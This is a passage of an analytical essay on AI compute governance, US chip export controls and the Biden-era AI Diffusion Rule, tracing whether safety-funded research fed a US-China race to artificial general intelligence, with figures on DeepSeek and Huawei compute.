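The first use of compute governance is visibility, or knowing who is building what. For example, chip sellers could report every transfer to an international register. Sastry and colleagues compared a lack of visibility to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet strength created pressure to build more American missiles. Reliable figures on compute might prevent a similar mistake about AI, although Sastry and colleagues conceded that better information could sometimes make racing worse.

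The second use is allocation, which means steering chips towards some projects and away from others. A government could buy most new chips for a "compute reserve" and release them faster or slower, perhaps after a six-monthly review of whether safety work was keeping up. Export controls are already a form of allocation, because they withhold chips from a country.

The third is enforcement. A cloud company could refuse a very large job until the customer submitted an independent audit of its model. The paper also considered building enforcement into the chips, but called this highly speculative.

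They spend a good part of the paper warning about the risks of these controls. Monitoring could expose private data, and a regulator that collected details of every large training run would be an attractive target for spies. An office that could switch off chips or set the pace of AI development would hold enormous power, which a company might capture or an authoritarian government might abuse. They therefore wanted to limit the controls to chips for AI data centres, which they estimated made up about one in every 400,000 chips made in 2022.

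Compute governance also misses some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. They could do this because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

Sastry and colleagues listed much the same drawbacks of the existing chip controls as Khan and Flynn had. They also warned that China might eventually build a wholly separate supply chain, which would reduce everyone else's ability to govern AI through compute. On this view, using the chip chokepoint against China could weaken it before anyone used it for safety.

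The Cairo Review describes compute governance as an effort to prevent misuse in general that narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The published record only loosely fits this account. Some researchers had written about compute and AI governance by 2018, but CSET's chip papers had been about China since 2019, and the fullest theory of compute as a safety tool appeared 16 months after the October 2022 rule. The two lines of work developed at the same time, and the work on China reached the government first.

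### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Biden's executive order of October 2023, which RAND researchers had helped draft, used compute to decide which American developers had to report. A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government beforehand and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a small model might help someone design a pathogen.

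The figures in Sastry and colleagues can be used to convert the main threshold, 10^26 operations, into chips and days. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 30 per cent of that speed, or 297 trillion operations a second, one chip would take about 94 million hours to reach the threshold. Forty thousand H100s would take 97 days.

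They wrote that 10^26 operations of computing would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same price of $5.60 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million. No known model had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order, so the threshold applied to the next generation of models and did not affect universities and start-ups.

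The order also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed. A company could therefore have to report a model without having to report the cluster it was trained on.

The order imposed these reporting duties but gave the government no new power to stop a training run that looked dangerous. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

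### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week earlier, on 13 January, BIS had issued a much stronger measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then created exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*, described three groups:

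- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no national cap.
- China, Russia and other countries already under restrictions remained cut off.
- Everyone else faced caps, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

The legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the caps in the same unit as the earlier chip rules, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,840. The table converts the main limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would take to perform 10^26 operations at 30 per cent of full speed.

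| Limit | Total allowed | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 78 days |
| The same, with assurances from its government | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 39 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 98 days |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 12 days |
| One small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6 years |

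Chips held by approved companies did not count towards a country's cap, so the ceiling was higher than the figure in the first row. Even 50,000 H100s could train a model above the executive order's threshold in under three months. The caps alone would not have kept capable AI out of the middle group, and the rule relied on other conditions to do that.

Large American cloud companies could get a single approval covering most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter of it outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. Approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the favoured countries.

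The security conditions were unusually specific. Server rooms could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet staff for ties to Chinese employers and keep the weights of advanced models on dedicated machines. They also had to limit how fast data could leave those machines, so that a thief could not quietly copy a model. Twice a year, they had to report the number and type of chips they held at each site.

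The rule would have imposed the first American export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). They would have covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies in the favoured countries could have received such weights under security conditions, but BIS would normally have refused everyone else. Developers that published their weights would have been exempt.

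The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified these measures by the danger that adversaries could use AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the risks of military uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but not loss of control. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added the commercial aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Still, the measures against theft would also have served the safety donors' purposes, since a developer cannot control a stolen model.

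### Who shaped the rule, and how it ended

The best-documented link to safety-funded research is Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 compute paper who had since joined RAND. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), which RAND published the day after BIS issued the rule, explained the rule to policymakers and described compute as its "strategic leverage point". Open Philanthropy had given money to RAND's work on technology and security. The speed of publication suggests that Heim had followed the plan closely, but press reports had described drafts of the rule days earlier, and explaining the rule doesn't show that he helped write it.

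The Cairo Review traces the rule to the theory of compute governance but offers no evidence about who drafted it. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) attributes it to "a broad interagency process". The rule's measures match what safety-funded researchers had been discussing, so their ideas probably had some influence. The evidence for that influence is much weaker than for the October 2022 controls, where former officials named the individuals who mattered.

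Nvidia immediately attacked the rule as "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 countries in the middle group and predicted that they would turn to suppliers outside the United States. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raised an objection that should worry safety donors more. The rule exempted published weights, which gave developers in capped countries a reason to publish their models, and nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

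On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The older controls on chips for China stayed in place.

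### Are export controls groundwork for safety?

Some defenders of the chip controls value them more for preparing governments to oversee AI than for slowing China. Licensing builds much of what safety regulation would need. BIS officials learned to define a powerful chip by measurement, and to correct the definition when Nvidia designed around it. The foreign direct product rule gave them authority over chips made in Taiwan. The Diffusion Rule would have added a regular count of chips at each site.

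Chip export controls left an obvious gap because American companies needed no licence to train models in the United States on chips they bought there. These companies were also the closest to building the most capable systems, and therefore the most likely to lose control of one first. Washington could deny chips to a Chinese laboratory regardless of how careful it was, but had no comparable power over American companies, even careless ones. The executive order did reach them, but only to collect information.

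The Diffusion Rule partly closed this gap. To use the worldwide approval, an American cloud company had to account for chips across its whole business. The wording in AGORA's copy is clumsy, but it appears to include sites in the favoured countries, which include the United States. The export rule would therefore have produced a partial register of American data centres. The register would have shown who held the chips, but much less about what those companies were training, and it would have left out any company that didn't want to build in the capped countries.

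Supporters reply that control of the chip supply has to come first. If the United States and China one day agree to limit the largest training runs, each will want to know where the other's chips are, and chips sold years earlier without any record would be hard to trace. If inspectors can account for only 80 per cent of a country's chips, the other 20 per cent may be enough for a secret project. Governments also need a way to cut off violators' supply, and they have to set it up before a crisis.

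That is a better argument for keeping records than for refusing sales. Khan's 2021 proposal began with reports on who was buying chips and moved to restrictions later. Even without a ban, Nvidia and TSMC would dominate the market, and having so few suppliers gives governments leverage. Refusing sales also has the drawback that Sastry and colleagues identified, since each Chinese chip that replaces an American one falls outside any American register.

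There may also be more time than the reply implies. Chips lose value as faster ones arrive, so chips sold without records matter less each year. They still matter, though, especially if better algorithms keep making old chips more useful.

The expertise and the authority over foreign-made chips are useful for safety. If the danger is loss of control, legal power over American developers matters most, and that would have to come from elsewhere, probably Congress.

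### Does compute still track capability?

All of this depends on the amount of compute indicating how capable, and so how dangerous, an AI system is. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues expected that link to weaken for any fixed threshold, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year. But they thought the most capable models would still need the most compute, so a regulator could keep finding the leaders by looking for the largest users.

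The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided a test of compute thresholds. It reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight for each training token, which puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the executive order's threshold of 10^26, so a rule set at that level would not have covered V3. It is also about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released 21 months before V3 and which V3 matched or beat on most common tests.

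Models that reason at run time also weaken the link between training compute and capability. They work through a problem at length before answering, and tend to do better when they use more computing. DeepSeek turned V3 into such a model, R1, and reported in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. Despite this small increase, R1 was far better at mathematics. Users can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer, and a report filed before training does not cover this extra computing.

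BIS had partly anticipated the first problem. Under the Diffusion Rule, the threshold for controlled weights would have risen automatically as published models improved, so that it covered only models better than those anyone could download. This would have kept the control from becoming pointless, but it is the wrong adjustment for safety. An unpublished model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because a published model can do the same, yet the rising threshold would have released it from control.

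Compute remains a better measure of what a company or country can do than of what one model can do. Reasoning at run time also uses chips, and serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents takes a great many chips. Chip counts therefore still indicate who can operate AI on a large scale, but a threshold based on training alone catches less and less. To find dangerous abilities, a regulator would have to test for them directly and use compute mainly to decide whom to test first.

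The Diffusion Rule was closer to the older view of compute. It restricted where approved companies could train the most advanced models but let them rent out chips for running finished models. It would have restricted those rentals only if the United States placed equivalent limits on domestic data centres.

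## 2024 to 2026: Whether the research fed a race with China

In its chip papers, CSET recommended holding China back but did not urge American companies to go faster. In 2024 two prominent people with roots in the AI safety movement urged them to do so, citing safety as one reason. That November a congressional commission proposed a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and effective altruists began arguing about how much of this was their fault.

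### The safety case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner helped run the Future Fund, a donor to effective altruist projects, before he became a researcher at OpenAI. His *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, presented AI as a decisive strategic technology. According to Transformer, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China.

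Aschenbrenner argued that a long lead would give developers time to work on safety. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which developers would most need to check what they had built. A developer with a two-month lead loses the race if it stops for three months, but one with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this in his words, as the ability to "cash in" parts of a lead to get safety right. He also thought the lead would let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

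Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. This would give it a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior military. Amodei had once been more worried about racing. The Cairo Review quotes his 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

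Amodei credited the entente strategy to a RAND draft, according to Transformer. By then Open Philanthropy had recommended at least $18.5 million for RAND's work on emerging technology. This is the most direct connection between a safety-funded think tank and a public call to race, but it is weak because RAND gets most of its money from the government and Open Philanthropy's grants may not have paid for the draft. Amodei might also have reached the same view without RAND, since he ran a company trying to build powerful AI.

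Both men had money at stake. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

### What the critics disputed

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that the entente strategy was gaining support among people in safety, technology and national security, and that some supporters privately called it "crush China". He thought the strategy was against America's security interests. If the two countries raced to AGI, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines", since it wouldn't matter much which country built the system if nobody could control it.

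*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. For the plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and the paper finds little sign of that in the second Trump administration. The paper also argues that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

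In the Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo was more worried about war. He objected to the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A government that believes in this idea has a reason to attack before a rival gains such a lead, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing data centres. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might also move against Taiwan, because TSMC makes the best AI chips there.

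Triolo blamed advocates of compute governance for much of this, and named CSET as an early driver and Open Philanthropy as its donor. He argued that a general safety idea had turned into containment of China. That account fits CSET's papers poorly, but he was right about the result, since by 2025 the United States strictly limited China's access to chips and placed almost no limits on what its own companies could train.

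Supporters of the controls reply that a country losing a race has more to gain from an agreement. If China had as many chips as the United States, it could expect to do well in a race and would have little reason to accept a mutual pause. This is plausible, but it requires an offer that China can accept. The entente would require authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies, which China's ruling party could not do without risking its hold on power. An agreement limited to dangerous AI would require much less.

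### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

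The journalist Garrison Lovely looked through the 793-page report and found no evidence for Helberg's claim. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. It also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and its recommendations did not mention AI safety. Lovely compared the claim to the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. He did not rule out that China was racing, but the commission presented no evidence that it was, despite having every reason to do so.

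### Is China's government racing to AGI?

China's public plans mostly focus on applying AI widely rather than on building AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through many industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without committing to a particular approach or date. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

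Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out push for AGI. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI programme would probably need.

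There is also some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing it, as has Zhipu. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Neither shows that the government is trying to build AGI, since the investment could fund factory robots and the travel instruction could have been given for commercial reasons.

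Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race talk in 2017, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which quotes him, agrees that China is not obviously racing, but adds "at any rate in public". That caution matters because official plans are weak evidence about secret ones. Low spending is also weak evidence that China has no interest in racing, since it may be partly the result of export controls that have made racing harder. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on larger models when they have fewer advanced chips.

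This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI but that their government, as of 2026, had not organised the country to get it, though it still could. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Transformer that Beijing still treats AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been accused of encouraging the idea of a race with China, but it has also paid for some of the best evidence against that idea. It has funded Sheehan's research and is Transformer's main funder.

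### The argument among effective altruists

The commission's proposal upset many effective altruists. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024), a forum post linking to the Reuters story, prompted one discussion. A user called sapphire wrote, "we contributed to this." Michael Dickens, another user, did not feel responsible. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the movement had some responsibility for Aschenbrenner, who had grown up on its ideas and been mentored by "Holden", apparently Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive.

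There was little evidence that any of this had influenced the commission. In a second discussion, under a post by Ben West, one commenter went through the list of people who had testified to the commission and found that CSET was the only organisation with ties to effective altruism. On a quick reading, neither of CSET's two testimonies clearly supported or opposed an arms race. David Mathers searched the commission's report for Aschenbrenner's name and did not find it.

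In the same discussion, a pseudonymous user, Dicentra, remembered CSET as "very anti-escalatory towards China". In Dicentra's account, CSET's early research showed that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed, and effective altruists helped with it because they feared that false alarm would cause an arms race. Dicentra conceded that the export-control work was harder to classify. Habryka replied that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness" and a reasonable precursor to the commission's report. Everything Habryka had read about their purpose was about beating China in AI. But Habryka praised Helen Toner for trying to calm hostility towards China.

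Dicentra's description fits CSET's low estimates of Chinese AI spending, while Habryka's fits its plans to stunt China's chip industry. Dicentra added that some supporters of the controls liked them because they set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI. Someone who fears AGI can consistently support that and oppose a Manhattan Project. But people outside the movement often didn't maintain this distinction. Amodei's entente, for example, combined controls on rivals with rapid scaling at home.

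Commenting on Larks's post, Karthik Tadepalli called export controls a declaration of hostility that was enough on its own to start an arms race. He reasoned that two economies have less to lose from an arms race once they no longer depend on each other. Habryka thought this too strong, but believed the work on controls had probably made race dynamics worse. China's record better supports Habryka's weaker claim. Almost four years after the October 2022 rule, Beijing was spending heavily to replace foreign chips but was not visibly racing to AGI.

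Another exchange under West's post shows that the dispute depends on how bad an AI loyal to China's values would be compared with a misaligned one. Dickens argued that pushing for a race was wrong even if there was only a 5 per cent chance that aligning AI would be hard. Habryka replied with a view that is common among effective altruists in AI policy but that Habryka does not hold. On this view, the two outcomes would be about equally bad, so a 5 per cent risk is worth taking to avoid a larger chance of a Chinese victory. Dickens thought the comparison unreasonable, since China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good lives.

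Suppose that racing adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control. Call the badness of a Chinese victory *b*, where 1 means as bad as losing control. Racing is then worth it only if it reduces the chance of a Chinese victory by more than 5/*b* points:

| How bad a Chinese victory is (*b*) | Reduction needed in the chance of a Chinese victory |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 5 points |
| 0.5 | more than 10 points |
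| 0.1 | more than 50 points |
| 0.05 | more than 100 points, which is impossible |

Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad can therefore support racing at levels of risk that someone like Dickens would find absurd. Research on chips can't settle this disagreement, which is about values and how a victorious Chinese government would behave.

Commenters also disagreed about where the hawkish views had come from. One thought that people mostly adopted them after moving to Washington, where it was risky to say that AI would be very powerful but that beating China to it was not urgent. Another remembered "we need to beat China" as a mainstream view in the movement shortly before ChatGPT came out. These are recollections on a web forum and prove little. But if the first commenter was right, being in Washington changed the researchers' views at least as much as their work changed views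 there.

### Who spread the race story

Transformer published the most detailed account of the story's origins in May 2026. The article is based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a research paper that the article's author produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. Coefficient Giving also funds the journalism centre where the author works. This is a reason for caution, because blaming Silicon Valley takes some of the blame off the funder. However, the author does name CSET, RAND and the Horizon fellowship among the influences on the Biden administration, and says who paid for them.

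Most of the article's examples come from companies with something to sell. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI that year, so one of its grantees was promoting the race story two years before CSET existed.

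The defence companies Palantir and Scale AI then urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

These companies would have known about China without safety donors. The safety movement contributed the idea that the first to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about this "decisive strategic advantage" well before ChatGPT, though Triolo notes that he was discussing open and closed AI development, not competition between great powers. Transformer reports that the idea became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.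 If coming second means permanent defeat, Washington has a much stronger reason to hurry than its long-standing trade rivalry with China gave it.

### The China argument against safety rules

The race with China became a standard argument against regulating AI companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found a recurring theme that it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Some testimony presented regulation itself as Chinese. One speaker cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

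In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that opponents also relied widely on economic arguments about innovation, and that the China argument seemed to work best in Washington. The China argument may have added to the pressure on Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

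The same article gives examples from national politics. Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said officials who favoured regulation changed their position when he brought up China. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American dominance.

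The argument spread further after Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Sacks exaggerated the order's effect, since it mostly required reports. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason for every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

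By 2025, both parties were describing AI as a race with China. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

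Officials also applied the race argument to international cooperation. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for joint regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In September 2026, Trump replied to growing calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

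### Did the chip research make the argument stronger?

To be persuaded by the China argument, a lawmaker must believe both that it matters enormously who leads in AI and that the race is close enough for a safety rule to change the result. The chip researchers strengthened the first belief by treating Chinese access to advanced computing as a major danger, but they weakened the second by showing how far behind China was in making chips.

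Some people in the safety movement used America's chip lead to argue for regulation. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in an essay that *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If a 2 per cent increase in cost reduced American compute by 2 per cent, the lead would fall from ten times to about 9.8 times. He estimated that chip exports had a far larger effect and could move the lead anywhere between 30 times and 1.7 times. On these figures, a politician who wants to beat China should defend export controls rather than worry about safety tests.

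His figures measure cost but not delay. A rule that delayed a model's release by six months could matter much more than its cost suggests, especially if Chinese companies are only months behind. Still, his argument shows that research on chips could help someone who wanted safety rules. Toner argued directly that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about Chinese AI should not determine American regulation.

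The companies and officials who used the China argument do not seem to have taken it from the chip research. If they opposed safety rules because they feared losing to China, they would probably have wanted strict chip controls too, but many did not. Sacks preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, and a trade association representing Meta, Microsoft and Amazon resisted tighter controls. Zuckerberg had also used China to argue against regulation in 2018, before CSET published anything. The industry would almost certainly have made the same case against SB 1047 and Biden's order if CSET had never existed.

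The research probably had more effect on the people the industry was trying to persuade. With the October 2022 controls, the government showed Congress and the public that it considered China's AI a threat serious enough to restrict a major American export. A Democrat who supported the controls for security reasons would find it harder to dismiss a lobbyist who mentioned China. The controls also made DeepSeek's success look more alarming, because it came despite them. Both effects are hard to measure, and a harder line on Chinese technology had support in both parties before Biden took office.

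In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Toner said that CSET's analysis had influenced the export controls but that the strategy behind them had become muddled. America's lead could help safety in the way Aschenbrenner described only if someone planned to give up part of it, and the lobbyists were arguing that America should not give up any.

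## 2025 and 2026: What the controls did to China's AI and what the American lead was used for

The chip controls are hard to evaluate because, as Toner told Wiblin, there had been "very little agreement" about what they were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a measure that would hurt China without saying how to tell whether it was working.

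Supporters of the controls have offered at least three goals for them. One was to deny the Chinese military the computing it needs for weapons. Another was to lengthen the American lead, which should leave Chinese models further behind than they would have been under free trade. The third, which safety donors care about most, was to gain time, and the controls achieved it only if American developers or officials used the lead to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken. The controls could achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

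The military goal has the clearest baseline. CSET researchers read 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, and every AI chip the contracts specified was American, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies were still buying small batches of Nvidia chips. Small batches are still useful to the military because a model that sorts satellite pictures needs far fewer chips than a frontier chatbot. The military can also download China's best published models and run them on Chinese chips. The controls have probably made military computing more expensive and difficult, but there is little public evidence that they have stopped any particular weapon.

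### DeepSeek

DeepSeek supplied the most quoted evidence that the controls had failed. It reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 rule. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $300,000 more at the same price.

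Those figures cover only the final, successful training runs. DeepSeek noted that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been about $41 million even at $20,000 each. Some people still compared the $5.6 million for one training run with an American company's annual spending on its whole business.

V3 is also a poor test of strict controls because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence about the gap in the first rule than about the rule that closed it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He had no reason to flatter American policy, though blaming the bans partly excuses his company's own shortcomings.

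R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI first released a comparable model, and many observers concluded that the American lead had nearly disappeared. By September 2025, OpenAI had moved on to stronger reasoning models that no Chinese company had matched, and Toner put the gap at about nine months, perhaps more.

### Huawei and the shares of world compute

The effect of the controls is clearest in the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates by a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded. Using customs records and domestic production, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute made since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its May 2025 count of large clusters put the American share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*,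 which uses Epoch's data on chip ownership and measures the chips by power, puts China's share at about 11 per cent. None of these figures counts the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres as Chinese, so Chinese developers have had access to more compute than the shares suggest.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. For 2028, Epoch projects that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together put it about 99 times ahead. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute.

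Memory is therefore the tighter limit today, and chip quality will be later. Chip quality depends on chipmaking machines, and Huawei is stuck with processes in the 5 to 7 nm class. This partly supports Toner's argument to Wiblin that the sound case was always for controlling the machines, and that Washington wrongly shifted its attention to chips while carrying out the machine controls badly. But China's advanced factories have progressed beyond 14 nm, whereas Khan and Flynn expected them to wear out. This isn't a fair test of their plan, because the machine controls were badly enforced.

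CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Taken literally, this means Huawei's starting output is less than half a per cent of Nvidia's 2027 output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures unless the two count chips differently, but both describe a gap that Huawei will not close soon.

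Although China has a small share of the world's compute, Chinese chips alone can support a training run of the size that worried Washington in 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia filled with Huawei's Ascend chips, with about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But at 30 per cent of full speed, 81,000 H100s would take 48 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order.

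According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible, and does the same for Liang's leaked comparisons of Huawei's and Nvidia's hardware.

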